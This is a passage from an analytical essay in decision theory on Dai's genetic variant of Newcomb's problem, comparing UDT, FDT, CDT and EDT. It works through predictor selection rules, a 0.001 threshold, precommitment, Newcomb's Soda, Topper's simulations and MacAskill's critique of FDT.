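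Even when everyone has the same information, UDT agents can do slightly better than if they all one-boxed. The predictor checks K as long as fewer than 200 of the 300 two-box. If each of them tosses a coin and two-boxes on heads, about 150 will two-box, and the chance that 200 or more will is less than one in a million. They then average almost exactly $1,000,500. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to toss a coin, but a predictor that reads only DNA cannot apply that rule. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) also regards a ban on randomising as unmotivated.

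The agents don't need coins, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations, as it did for Dai's two labelled copies. For example, they could two-box if they were born between January and June and one-box otherwise. The argument for one-boxing shows only that enough UDT agents should one-box for the predictor's search to find K. If they must all do the same thing, then they should all one-box.

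### Selection rules and the 0.001 threshold

To match the chewing-gum case as closely as possible, Dai first assumed that the predictor draws at random from all human genes and happens to pick one that is correlated with two-boxing. The same boxes are then full in both multiverses, and UDT agents have an extra $1,000 in the one where they two-box.

Suppose the list has 20,000 genes and a UDT agent carries only one of them, U. The predictor draws U with probability 1 in 20,000 under either policy. The one-boxing policy is worth $999,950 and the two-boxing policy $1,000,950.

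Oesterheld objected that UDT agents in the two-boxing multiverse would probably have the two-boxing gene and so would miss the $1,000,000. He also asked why the predictor would look at any other gene. After Dai explained the random draw, Oesterheld accepted the calculation, but said he had more or less meant a predictor that looks at the most common gene correlated with two-boxing. Dai thought that many readers implicitly assume such a predictor, and that this explains why one-boxing seems right to them. They agreed about what follows from each rule for selecting the gene, but disagreed about whether the gum case involves anything like a search.

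A single inequality covers all the rules. Let *a* be the probability that the predictor checks a gene the agent has if her policy is to two-box, and *b* the same probability if her policy is to one-box. The policies are worth:

One-box: (1 − b) × $1,000,000

Two-box: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is worth more if (a − b) × $1,000,000 > $1,000, which means

a − b > 0.001.

A UDT agent should therefore one-box if a policy of two-boxing raises the chance that the predictor checks her own gene by more than 0.1 percentage points. An evidentialist uses the same threshold but counts any correlation between her act and an empty box, even one due to a shared cause. The UDT agent counts only a difference that follows from her policy.

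Neal describes a related predictor, which sorts people into categories and predicts that each person will do what most people in her category have done. He defines categories by traits like having a college education and high blood pressure, but a gene could also define one. This predictor doesn't have to select one gene for the whole population, so it doesn't matter whether carriers of U outnumber carriers of K. It fills the boxes of U's carriers if they one-box and leaves them empty if they two-box. Neal defends two-boxing against such a predictor on causal grounds.

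The table below compares the rules for the invented population. Its middle columns give a − b, the increase in the chance that a UDT agent finds her box empty if UDT agents two-box.

| How the predictor decides | 300 UDT agents | 150 UDT agents | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always checks the same gene | 0 | 0 | Two-box |
| It draws from all human genes | 0 | 0 | Two-box |
| It draws from the genes that go with two-boxing | 0.5 | 0.5 | One-box |
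| It checks the commonest gene among two-boxers | 1 | 0 | One-box with 300, two-box with 150 |
| It goes by what each gene's carriers usually do | 1 | 1 | One-box |

In the third row, U and K are both associated with two-boxing if UDT agents two-box, so the predictor has an even chance of drawing U. If UDT agents one-box, the predictor can only draw K. The UDT agents' influence shrinks as the number of genes like K grows. It falls to the threshold when there are 999 such genes, including K, because the chance of drawing U is then 1 in 1,000.

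The agent may not know which rule the predictor follows. Let r be the probability that it searches for the commonest two-boxing gene, and suppose that otherwise it picks a gene without regard to anyone's choices. Let c be the probability that her gene would be the commonest if people like her two-boxed. She should one-box if

r × c > 0.001.

If she is sure that c is 1, she should two-box only if she is more than 99.9% confident that the predictor's choice of gene was a coincidence. If UDT agents are rare and c is only 1%, she one-boxes only if r is above 10%. c might realistically be much smaller, since few people have heard of UDT and nobody knows of a gene for it.

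Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reached the same fraction without using logical correlation. He imagines a legislator or public official who can influence how a whole population makes decisions, through education or regulation, and wants people to end up with as much money as possible. He assumes that followers of CDT two-box and that followers of EDT one-box. Let Δ be the amount by which giving people CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a prediction that they will two-box. CDT then does better if

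Δ < x/z,

where x is the small sum and z the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001.

A causalist can accept this result, because the official intervenes before the prediction and causally affects it. The result supports the arithmetic of the threshold and shows that a causalist choosing for everyone would use the same number. It doesn't support the first step of Dai's argument, because the genetic problem has no such official and the agent chooses only for herself. Sjölander's model also treats people as acting independently, and he leaves interactions between them to later work. But in the 1,000-person example, whether one UDT agent's box is full depends on what the other 299 do.

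### What the agent learns from the study

When the predictor draws from all human genes, Dai's verdict also requires the agent to keep her prior probabilities. The following example, which is not Dai's, shows why.

Suppose again that the predictor draws one gene at random from a list of 20,000. Nine of these genes are associated with two-boxing whatever UDT agents do. A UDT agent has gene U and none of the nine. She now learns that the gene the predictor drew is associated with two-boxing.

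Consider first an agent who conditions on this news but still takes into account that everyone with her procedure chooses as she does. If they one-box, only the nine genes go with two-boxing. The predictor must have drawn one of those, so her box is full and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If they two-box, there are ten such genes and the predictor is equally likely to have drawn any of them. Two-boxing is then worth

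0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000.

She one-boxes, but before she learned anything about the gene, two-boxing was worth $1,000 more. We can see what changed by counting all 20,000 equally likely worlds. "Linked" means the agent learns that the gene goes with two-boxing.

| Gene the predictor draws | Worlds | UDT agents two-box | UDT agents one-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nine | 9 | Linked, $1,001,000 | Linked, $1,000,000 |
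| U | 1 | Linked, $1,000 | Not linked, $0 |
| Any other gene | 19,990 | Not linked, $1,001,000 | Not linked, $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row. The conditioning agent overlooks this because she averages over only the worlds in which she gets the news. There are ten of those if UDT agents two-box and nine if they one-box. The tenth is the world where the predictor drew U. If UDT agents one-box, U no longer goes with two-boxing, so she doesn't get the news in that world, but her box there is still empty.

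If we average over the same ten worlds for both policies, two-boxing is still worth $901,000, but one-boxing is worth $900,000. A rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives this result. An agent may ignore worlds in which she never receives the input, if those worlds are also logically independent of her output. She does not then rescale the probabilities of the remaining worlds. If she is deciding only what to do on hearing that the gene is linked, she can ignore the 19,990 worlds in the last row. She can't ignore the world where the predictor drew U, because whether she hears the news there depends on her policy.

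The homeowner with the termite letter makes the same mistake if she pays. In both cases, the agent who conditions prefers a policy that avoids bad news without changing the probability of the bad outcome.

The figures of $1,000,000 and $901,000 would be correct from the start if the predictor had drawn only from genes that go with two-boxing. One-boxing would then reduce the chance that it draws U, from one in ten to zero. An agent who conditions on the news that the gene is linked assigns the same probabilities whether the predictor searched for such a gene or found one by chance. Dai's distinction between a search and a coincidence therefore makes no difference to her, and she one-boxes in both cases. Only an agent who reasons from the prior can treat the two cases differently.

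This also answers Oesterheld's doubt that the random draw would be a Newcomb-like problem, since the predictor mostly looks at genes that have nothing to do with two-boxing. It hardly is one before the agent learns anything. It becomes one when she learns that the gene is linked to two-boxing, because agents who condition on this and agents who don't then give different answers.

When the predictor searches for the most common gene among two-boxers, the same news makes no difference, because any gene found this way is bound to be associated with two-boxing. More detailed news could matter. In the 1,000-person example, if the agent read that only 60% of two-boxers have the gene, she could infer that the UDT agents in the study had two-boxed and that the predictor was checking U. An agent who conditions on this takes both boxes, since the opaque box must be empty and the $1,000 is all she can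 get.

### Binding oneself before the study

A follower of CDT can also see that the predictor's search depends on what people choose. Suppose she carries U and knows before the study begins that she will take part. She can bind herself to one-box in both the study and the later game. By Yudkowsky's precommitment test, she had no causal reason to do this when the predictor was always going to check the same gene. Here her choice is part of the data, so it can affect which gene the predictor checks.

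One causalist's choice to bind herself to one-boxing usually has far too small an effect to change which gene the predictor checks. If the other 299 carriers of U two-box, binding herself reduces the number of two-boxers with U from 300 to 299, which is still well above the 200 with K, so the predictor still checks U. She gets nothing if she has bound herself and $1,000 if she hasn't, so she stays free and two-boxes. If all 300 carriers are causalists who reason this way, they get $1,000 each. A UDT agent in the same position compares 300 two-boxers with none, because she treats her decision as settling the other 299 choices too.

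The causalist can use the 0.001 rule too, but for her the difference is the chance that her single choice tips the result. If the predictor breaks ties at random, and she thinks the number of two-boxers among the other 299 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 299, that chance is about 1 in 300. This is above 0.001, so she should bind herself. In a study a thousand times larger, the chance would be about 1 in 300,000, and she should not. She is like a voter in a large election who cares only about the result. Neal argues that CDT is right to recommend staying at home, on the usual assumptions about voters' motives.

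Causalists could do better with a contract. At least 101 of the 300 must one-box to bring the number of two-boxers with U below 200. If the contract binds its signatories only when exactly 101 people have signed, a causalist has good reason to sign once 100 others have, because the last signature is decisive. The signatories get $1,000,000 each, but the 199 who stay out get $1,001,000, so everyone would prefer to leave the signing to others. UDT agents reach a similar result without a contract or any communication, but they need a true belief that their choices are correlated, which the contract does not require.

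*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* uses a puzzle called Newcomb's Soda, in which a soda takes the place of the gene and a choice of ice cream takes the place of the boxes, with chocolate corresponding to one-boxing. The essay argues that if every subject in the study made a lasting commitment in advance, evidential reasoning recommends committing oneself to chocolate as well. The agent's commitment then resembles those that produced the statistics, so she can take it as evidence about her own soda. A causalist who binds herself relies instead on the small causal effect of her own entry in the data.

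### Could abstaining from gum change who has the gene?

Oesterheld was not convinced that a search makes the genetic problem different from the chewing-gum case. He pointed out that the body always reads CGTA and eventually produces an abscess, just as the predictor always reads the two-boxing gene and uses it to set the payout. The rest of the DNA is present in both cases but doesn't affect the outcome. He also suggested that a UDT agent who abstains from gum changes whether other UDT agents chew it, and hence whether their genes include CGTA. He saw one exception, an agent who knows that CGTA has no influence on her final decision. The story doesn't include this condition, and if it did, an EDT agent would chew gum too.

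Dai had already argued that the gum case is different because nothing in it searches for the genes that gum-chewers have and then gives their carriers abscesses. The same gene goes with both chewing gum and abscesses by coincidence, so a policy has no search to influence.

Suppose that half of 300 UDT agents carry CGTA. On the death rates in Yudkowsky's story, about 146 of them die if they all chew gum and 165 if they all abstain. Abstaining weakens the correlation between CGTA and gum across the population, because 150 carriers have stopped chewing. Researchers might even conclude that CGTA is not a gum-chewing gene. But the same 150 people still carry it and are just as prone to abscesses. In the genetic problem, by contrast, a gene that is no longer correlated with two-boxing does its carriers no harm. Oesterheld's suggestion requires that CGTA help determine which decision procedure a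 person has, not merely how much she likes gum. If it does, the agent's policy is evidence about her genes, but it does not follow that the policy affects them.

Still, Dai's answer is not quite right, because in Yudkowsky's story natural selection connects the gene with the habit. Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that CGTA might stay common because it arises often by mutation or has other benefits. A further mutation that made CGTA also switch on genes for gum-chewing would then protect carriers and spread. Oesterheld noticed that evolution might complicate the comparison, but he did not pursue the point.

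Natural selection works in the opposite direction from the predictor, which starts with people who two-box and withholds money from everyone who shares their gene. Among people prone to abscesses, selection favors a protective habit over many generations. A policy of abstaining from that habit would not cause selection to remove the abscesses.

Even so, such a policy could change how many UDT agents carry CGTA. Take 1,000 UDT agents, half of them carriers. Suppose, unrealistically, that everyone who escapes a fatal abscess has exactly one child with the same genes, that nobody else has children, and that the children follow their parents' policy.

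| | UDT agents chew gum | UDT agents abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the first generation | 515 | 450 |
| Children who carry CGTA | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Children who die of abscesses | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Children who survive | 429 | 396 |

If UDT agents abstain, far fewer of their children carry CGTA, as Oesterheld suspected, but that is because almost all the first-generation carriers died without having children. Someone in the second generation who took her own existence for granted might favour abstaining, since the risk is then 12.0% rather than 16.7%. She would be making the same mistake as the agent who conditioned on the random draw, by averaging only over the people who are left. Chewing gum saves 65 lives in the first generation and also leaves more people alive in the second. An agent who judges policies from the prior therefore chews gum, even if selection somewhat affects who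 carries the gene.

Dai's emphasis on a search is too narrow in another respect. With 150 UDT agents in the population, the predictor does search for the most common two-boxing gene, but their policy has no effect on what it finds. Neal's predictor doesn't have to search for a gene, yet it responds to what the carriers of each gene have usually done. The agent's policy makes a difference when the choices of people who share the agent's procedure affect the good or bad outcome strongly enough to pass the threshold.

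The same test can lead to a different choice about gum if we change the story. Suppose an insurer studies gum-chewers, finds the most common gene among them and refuses to insure anyone who has it. UDT agents who share a gene would then have a reason to give up gum if there were enough of them to affect which gene the insurer found. But giving up gum would still raise their risk of dying from an abscess, so they would have to weigh that risk against the value of the insurance.

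## Whether the people in the study share the agent's decision procedure

In the previous section, the UDT agents could change which gene the predictor checked because 300 of them had taken part in the study and had chosen there as they would in the game. Dai's argument works only if the participants follow the agent's decision procedure, face the same kind of problem and have the same information, including the news that a study has linked a gene to two-boxing. An ordinary study of human choices would probably meet none of these conditions.

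### The same procedure and the same problem

Suppose nobody in the study follows UDT. Carriers of gene U may have two-boxed because they accepted the causalist's argument, or one-boxed because they accepted the evidentialist's. Either way, UDT didn't influence which gene the predictor found, so a UDT agent who plays later should take both boxes. She gets $1,000 if the participants' choices led the predictor to identify U, and $1,001,000 if they led it to identify a gene she lacks.

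A participant's decision procedure only has to match the agent's in the case at hand. Dai allowed for subroutines that agree with the agent's procedure on only some inputs. A participant who would disagree with UDT about the termite letter still counts as a match if she uses the same reasoning as the agent to choose between the boxes.

The participants might also have followed UDT but faced a different problem. The table below uses the same population as before, in which 300 UDT agents carry U and 200 compulsive two-boxers carry K. The last two columns give a UDT agent's winnings in the later game.

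| Problem in the study | Gene the predictor then checks | One-box in the game | Two-box in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's original problem | K | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Genetic problem with a gene fixed in advance | U | $0 | $1,000 |
| The same problem as the game | K if UDT agents one-box, U if they two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

UDT agents one-box in Newcomb's original problem and two-box when the gene is fixed in advance, in both cases for reasons unrelated to the later game. Their policy for the game therefore doesn't affect what the predictor finds, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

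The second row assumes that the participants did not foresee the game. If they had thought it more than 0.1% likely that a predictor would use their data this way, they would have given up $1,000 in the study to protect $1,000,000 later.

### Participants who have read a study

A policy can assign different actions to people who have read about the gene and people who have not, so UDT agents may act differently in an ordinary study than they do after reading its results.

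Oesterheld tried to close this gap in the comments on his post by suggesting that the researchers might tell the participants that a study already existed, which would put the participants in the same position as the agent. He wanted them to resemble her closely enough for the results to apply, but not so closely that it would be natural to call them simulations of her.

This stipulation leads to a regress. If the participants have read a genuine earlier study that meets the same condition, the participants in that study must have read a still earlier one. Some group must have gone first, with no earlier study to read. Oesterheld allowed that the researchers could lie to this group.

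The lie works only if the invented report matches the true one that later readers see. In the population of 1,000, 60% of two-boxers share a gene if the UDT agents two-box, and 100% do if the UDT agents one-box, so researchers writing a precise report would not know in advance which figure to invent. A vaguer report, that most two-boxers share a gene that one-boxers lack, is true in both cases. An agent who reads it cannot tell whether she is in the first study or in the game, but this makes no difference to a UDT agent, because her policy assigns the same act to both.

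Suppose instead that the researchers are honest and run a numbered series of studies. Each group reads the results of the group before it, and the predictor uses those results to decide which gene to check. If the UDT agents in group 4 two-box, each gains $1,000, but the predictor then checks U for group 5, and each UDT agent there loses $1,000,000.

An agent whose prior leaves open which group she will be in should one-box in every group except the last, whose results nobody will use. But if her prior places her in group 4 and she cares only about her own winnings, she should two-box, because the results from group 3 have already determined which gene the predictor checks in her case. If UDT agents in every group reason this way, those in all the later groups get $1,000 each. In an honest series, the right choice therefore depends on what the agent's prior leaves open, and Oesterheld's description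 does not specify that prior.

### When the correlation vanishes

Participants who match the agent perfectly create a different problem, because people who reason alike act alike. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Demski, use this point against the smoking lesion problem. An evidentialist who lives among other evidentialists refrains from smoking because she believes that smokers tend to have the lesion, and her neighbours do the same. Nobody smokes, so smoking isn't correlated with the lesion, and her belief is false.

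For the belief to be true, the other people would have to use a different decision procedure, and she would have to be unaware of both this and her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem gives her false information, and that EDT's defenders can fairly complain about it.

This conclusion assumes that people do not smoke by accident, or that such accidents are unrelated to the lesion. Suppose 1,000 evidentialists all intend to refrain from smoking, and half of them have the lesion. If 2% of those with the lesion slip and smoke anyway, compared with 1% of the others, then 10 of the 15 smokers (67%) have the lesion, compared with just under 50% of the abstainers. That gap of 17 percentage points gives an evidentialist more than enough reason to keep refraining, so her belief in a correlation would be correct.

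Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which accidents sustain a correlation. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. An evidentialist who almost always takes the $1 will infer that if she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has struck her and she will end up $900 poorer. She therefore takes the $1, which keeps the inference true. A follower of CDT or FDT who heard the same statistic about herself would take the $100 anyway, so the statistic would be wrong about her.

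The correlation also vanishes in a population made up entirely of UDT agents. If all 1,000 have the same information, they all one-box or all two-box, so no gene can distinguish two-boxers from one-boxers. Yet they may still have a reason to one-box. Suppose the predictor checks each agent for the gene that is most common among two-boxers. If everyone two-boxes, this is the most common gene in the population, and if everyone has it, they all get $1,000. If everyone one-boxes, the predictor has no two-boxers to examine and presumably fills every box.

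The evidentialist's reason for refraining came from comparing people within one population, and it disappears once they all act alike. A UDT agent compares a population made up entirely of one-boxers with one made up entirely of two-boxers, so she does not need a correlation within either.

She does need a predictor that responds to the difference. If it looks for a gene that is significantly more common among two-boxers than one-boxers, it will find none under either policy. Assuming it fills the boxes when it finds nothing, UDT agents should two-box and collect $1,001,000 each.

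Oesterheld's agent has read that a gene distinguishes the two groups. If this is true, the study must have included people who decide differently from her, such as the compulsive two-boxers. Anyone who then tells her that all the participants were UDT agents with her information is misinforming her, just as the lesion story misinforms the evidentialist.

### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda problem makes the participants' knowledge easier to examine because the agent is a participant herself. In a double-blind trial, each subject drinks one of two sodas and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. One soda creates a strong but unconscious desire for chocolate, and the other does the same for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate-favouring soda receive $1,000,000, and anyone who chooses vanilla receives $1,000.

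*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* considers four versions. Each soda is equally likely, and p is the probability that a subject chooses the flavour her soda favours.

| p | Chocolate | Vanilla | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Vanilla |
| 90% (the original) | $900,000 | $101,000 | Chocolate |
| 99.9999% | $999,999 | $1,001 | Chocolate |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Chocolate |

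EDT switches from vanilla to chocolate when p passes 50.05%, as it switches to one-boxing in the genetic problem. CDT recommends vanilla throughout.

The essay holds that the evidential figures apply to the agent only if the earlier subjects knew what she knows. If they didn't know that the sodas and the ice creams were linked, none of them considered the argument for chocolate that she is now considering. Her choice is then no evidence about her soda, and she should choose vanilla. The essay says the same of the chewing-gum case. If the people in the study knew nothing of the gene, abstaining is as irrational as giving a hospital the wrong postal address while waiting for biopsy results. People with cancer are no less likely to give the wrong address than people without it, so hearing nothing from the hospital is no evidence of being healthy.

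The essay recommends chocolate if the earlier subjects did know about the link, and abstaining from gum if the people in the gum study knew what the agent knows. Some cases fall in between, such as a study whose participants had heard rumours that a taste for gum runs in families.

An evidentialist needs only a slight suspicion that the earlier subjects were informed. Let w be the probability that they were and that the original figure of 90% applies to her, and suppose that otherwise her choice is no evidence about her soda. Choosing chocolate then raises the probability that she drank the lucrative soda by 0.8 × w. She should choose it if

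w × 0.8 × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means if w is above 0.125%.

One of the essay's commenters objected that informed subjects would destroy the correlation. Subjects who had settled on a decision theory before the trial would choose their ice cream regardless of their soda. Among 1,000 committed evidentialists, for example, about 500 would drink each soda and all 1,000 would eat chocolate, winning $500,000 each on average. Committed causalists would all eat vanilla and average $501,000. The figures of $900,000 and $101,000 would be wrong for both groups.

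The essay's author replied that the sodas might affect which decision theory a subject finds convincing. Most people who drank the vanilla-favouring soda would then be drawn to causal reasoning, and most of the others to evidential reasoning. This makes the problem consistent, but it leaves the agent little to decide. As the commenter pointed out, if she held her theory before drinking the soda and keeps it afterwards, the soda does not affect her choice. If the soda can change her theory, drinking it may undo whatever she concluded beforehand.

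A UDT agent should choose vanilla even if every subject was informed. The researchers assign the sodas at random, without regard to the subjects' choices, so a policy of choosing chocolate gives her the same 50% chance of the $1,000,000 as a policy of choosing vanilla. Dai's argument requires both informed participants and a predictor that acts on their choices.

### Selection bias

Another objection is that naive EDT commits selection bias. An evidentialist who reads that most smokers have the lesion treats herself, when she imagines smoking, as a random draw from the people who smoke. But those people smoked because they felt like it, whereas she would be smoking after reasoning about the lesion. How she came to smoke is part of her evidence, and it makes her an unusual smoker.

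A commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* gives an example in which the mistake is obvious. Researchers find that almost all the children they observed at one preschool grow up richer than those they observed at another. A parent could briefly take her child to the first preschool at the right time of day, but having been to the same place as the successful children would not improve the child's prospects. The commenter also asks whether people could give themselves a gene for having rich parents by learning to speak as the rich do.

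The essay describes a case in which the sampling matters. In its game with two buttons, pressing A is correlated with having a gene for a long life. Suppose that 90% of people with this good gene press A without thinking, and 10% of people with the bad gene press A because of evidential reasoning. If the two genes are equally common, 90% of those who press A have the good gene. But everyone who presses A because of evidential reasoning has the bad gene, so an evidentialist who knows this has no reason to press A. The essay accepts this, but treats it as a different game from the one in which the prediction covers everybody, however they reason.

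Evidentialists can respond by comparing themselves only with people who are similar enough and acted in similar enough circumstances, but it is hard to say how much similarity is enough. If the group contains only people who reason exactly as the agent does, they all act alike and the correlation vanishes. If it contains both smokers and abstainers, some of them decide differently from her, and she may learn little about herself from their choices.

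Dai's argument avoids this difficulty because a UDT agent asks what the study would have found under each policy, rather than inferring her gene by treating herself as a draw from the study's participants. She therefore needs to know how many participants would have followed her policy.

### The share of carriers who follow the policy

In the population of 1,000, all 300 carriers of U follow the agent's policy. Suppose now that only a share c of them do, and that the rest one-box whatever she does. (In the previous section, c stood for a probability.) If her policy is to two-box, there are 300 × c two-boxers with gene U and 200 with gene K. The predictor checks U only if

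300 × c > 200,

which means that c must exceed two thirds. If c is 60%, only 180 carriers of U two-box. The predictor checks K under either policy, so she should two-box. If c is 70%, the number is 210, and she should one-box.

This is much more demanding than the psychological twins' prisoner's dilemma, where a 0.1% chance of sharing a procedure was enough because a single matching choice was worth $1,000,000. Here the predictor goes by how many people make each choice, and 180 matching choices are worth nothing.

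If the agent is sure that the predictor searches for the most common gene and that she carries U, she should one-box as long as she thinks the probability that c exceeds two thirds is more than 0.1%. If she puts this probability at 1%, one-boxing gains her $10,000 on average and costs her $1,000.

Chance also lowers the threshold. Suppose each of the other carriers independently has a 60% probability of following her policy. On average about 180 will follow it, but there is still a little under a 1% chance that more than 200 will, which is enough that she should one-box. With independent carriers, she should switch at a probability of about 58%.

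The threshold also depends on what the remaining carriers of U do.

| Share of the other carriers who two-box | The policy decides the gene if c is above |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| A quarter | 55.6% |
| Half | 33.3% |
| Two thirds | 0% |
| All | 33.3% |

If two thirds of the others two-box, their number is so close to the 200 carriers of K that a few followers can change the result. If all the others two-box, the predictor checks U unless enough followers one-box to bring the number of two-boxers below 200.

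### Estimating the share for human beings

An agent cannot find c by counting how many carriers chose as she did. If 250 of the 300 carriers one-boxed, some may have been evidentialists and others may have acted on a hunch. The followers are those who would have two-boxed if her procedure had recommended it, but a study records only what people actually did.

Giving people several problems on which the theories disagree would help show whether they share the agent's procedure. Someone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, chews gum, ignores the termite letter and pays in counterfactual mugging gives UDT's answer each time. Ordinary followers of CDT or EDT would not give all four answers. Giving all four would be some evidence of a shared procedure, though different procedures can agree on these problems and disagree on others.

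A guessing contest gives a reason to doubt that people's reasoning matches closely. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a Danish newspaper competition in which 19,196 people tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33.33. If the others have worked this out, the best guess is 22.22. Repeating this reasoning leads towards 0, which everyone would have guessed if they had all followed it to the end. The winning guess was 21.6, so the average was about 32.4.

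Topper's discussion of the game suggests that only a few people will match a given player's thinking exactly. That makes a value of c close to 1 implausible for an argument with as many steps as Dai's. The contest is only indirect evidence, though, because people who stop at different steps may still choose the same box.

Topper focuses on what happens when agents inherit their decision theories. The simulations start with up to 10,000 agents. In one, random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7 and mutual defection gives each 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Agents with higher winnings are more likely to reproduce. Offspring have the same decision theory as their parent, but in each generation 0.1% of the population switches to a random type.

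If a partner's choice matches an FDT agent's 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. The agent should cooperate if their choices match more than 75% of the time. In the simulation, each agent receives an imperfect signal of its partner's type. When the signal was accurate 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than causalists. At about 65% accuracy, FDT agents eventually dominated.

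They also took over when causalists began with a large majority, but they started cooperating with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size. Without mutation, causalists kept their majority of about nine to one. As with the carriers of U, sharing a procedure brought little benefit until enough agents shared it.

Inheritance could explain why a gene and a decision procedure go together, as Dai's argument assumes for gene U. Imagine a harmless marker gene that passes down a family line whose first member follows FDT. With Topper's mutation rate and three types of agent, and ignoring natural selection, the share of carriers who follow FDT after n generations would be

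1/3 + 2/3 × 0.999ⁿ.

It would take about 690 generations to fall to two thirds. But Topper built inheritance into the simulation, so the results are not evidence that people inherit decision procedures. Topper's case for applying FDT to people also depends on their decisions being at least modestly correlated, which the paper does not measure.

The simulation also shows how agents with identical procedures can act differently. FDT agents cooperate if the signal identifies their partner as another FDT agent, and defect otherwise. When the signal is 90% accurate, two FDT agents make the same choice only 82% of the time, because in the other 18% of cases exactly one receives a false signal. Topper notes that this happens even in a population entirely of FDT agents, where the signal should make no difference.

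Participants who misread the report of an earlier study would have a similar effect. If all 300 carriers of U followed UDT but 105 of them one-boxed because they misunderstood the report, c would be only 65%. The predictor would then check K regardless of what the other 195 did.

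## Predictors who rely on statistics and the objection from arbitrary lines

In Dai's argument, the predictor knows only the agent's DNA and what other people's choices suggest about it. When Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT, they had in mind a predictor that models how the agent herself decides. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that FDT cannot treat these two kinds of predictor differently without drawing an arbitrary line. Three of his objections apply to the medical cases.

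### Scots who one-box

MacAskill's objection about statistical predictors runs as follows:

1. A predictor can do better than chance without modelling the agent. It may know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. It may know how she has acted before, or it may have painted the $1,000 box her favourite colour, so that she will struggle to leave it behind.
2. Any predictor that does better than chance can create a Newcomb problem.
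3. Such a predictor runs nothing like the agent's procedure, so its forecast is merely correlated with her choice.
4. FDT ignores mere correlation, so it recommends two-boxing.
5. Most ways of predicting people are like this. FDT therefore two-boxes in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was the reason for inventing it.

Relaxing the theory to allow approximations does not obviously help. Levinstein and Soares count a twin's choice as dependent on the agent's if she runs "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm. But a predictor that knows only where someone comes from does not run even an approximation of that person's algorithm.

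The second premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose 70% of Scots one-box, compared with 30% of the English, and the predictor fills the box for every Scot and nobody else.

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Scots, box full | 700 people get $1,000,000 | 300 people get $1,001,000 |
| 1,000 English, box empty | 300 people get $0 | 700 people get $1,000 |

One-boxers average $700,000 and two-boxers $301,000. But a Scot who knows her nationality and how the predictor works can be sure her opaque box is full, so even an evidentialist in her position takes both boxes. The case is a Newcomb problem only for someone who doesn't know her nationality or how the predictor works. The objection is stronger for genes, because people usually don't know which ones they carry.

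Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, suggested that FDT's defenders could simply accept two-boxing here. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction. In the comments on the published version, Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about what is in the box, from functional ones, in which the contents depend on the output of the agent's procedure. The version with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, since the agent can see the money. Demski would not be surprised if some problems were evidential but not functional, and he sees no clear reason to one-box in those.

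Demski concedes part of the objection. He thinks FDT two-boxes more often than one would like, and some formal models share this fault. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent has enough computing power to work out what a weaker predictor has forecast. The agent treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes, as predicted. Demski regards avoiding such failures as a requirement for a future account of logical dependence.

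His other reply is that the Scottish regularity must have some explanation, which may connect the agent's choice with other people's. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale is part of the reason she two-boxes. If she one-boxed instead, perhaps those 10% would too. He adds that this may not be enough to change the prediction.

Whether it is enough depends on how the predictor uses its statistics. Suppose the predictor surveyed 1,000 Scots, including 100 readers of the tale, and fills the box for Scots if most of those surveyed one-boxed.

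| One-boxers among the other 900 | If the readers two-box | If the readers one-box | Better policy for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 440, box empty | 540, box full | One-box |
| 600 | 600, box full | 700, box full | Two-box |

If the predictor instead filled the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers, the 100 readers would always change that probability by ten percentage points. That change is worth $100,000 to each of them, so they should one-box.

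Demski's reply works only if the tale gave its readers a common way of reasoning about the boxes. If it gave them unrelated reasons that all favour two-boxing, supposing that one reader concluded differently changes nothing about the others. The surveyed readers must also have faced the same problem with the same information, as the participants in Dai's study must.

The same distinction applies to MacAskill's other predictors. If the agent's record consists of her choices in earlier Newcomb problems that she could not distinguish from this one, her policy determined the record, and she should one-box. Her policy probably did not determine a record of parking fines. The painted box gives her no reason to one-box, because her liking for green does not depend on what her decision procedure outputs.

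### A condition with and without a reader

MacAskill imagines a physical condition S, such as a lesion, that makes people tend to one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. If S does both by itself, FDT recommends two-boxing, because nobody is predicting anything. He then adds an intermediary who examines the agent, sees that S will make her one-box, and puts the money in. The same people one-box and the same boxes are full, yet a follower of FDT will presumably switch to one-boxing, since she now faces a predictor. The objection is that it seems arbitrary for her choice to depend on whether the influence of S passes through somebody else.

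MacAskill then imagines a range of intermediaries who understand what they are doing only partly or not at all. In another series, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point in each series, FDT has to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

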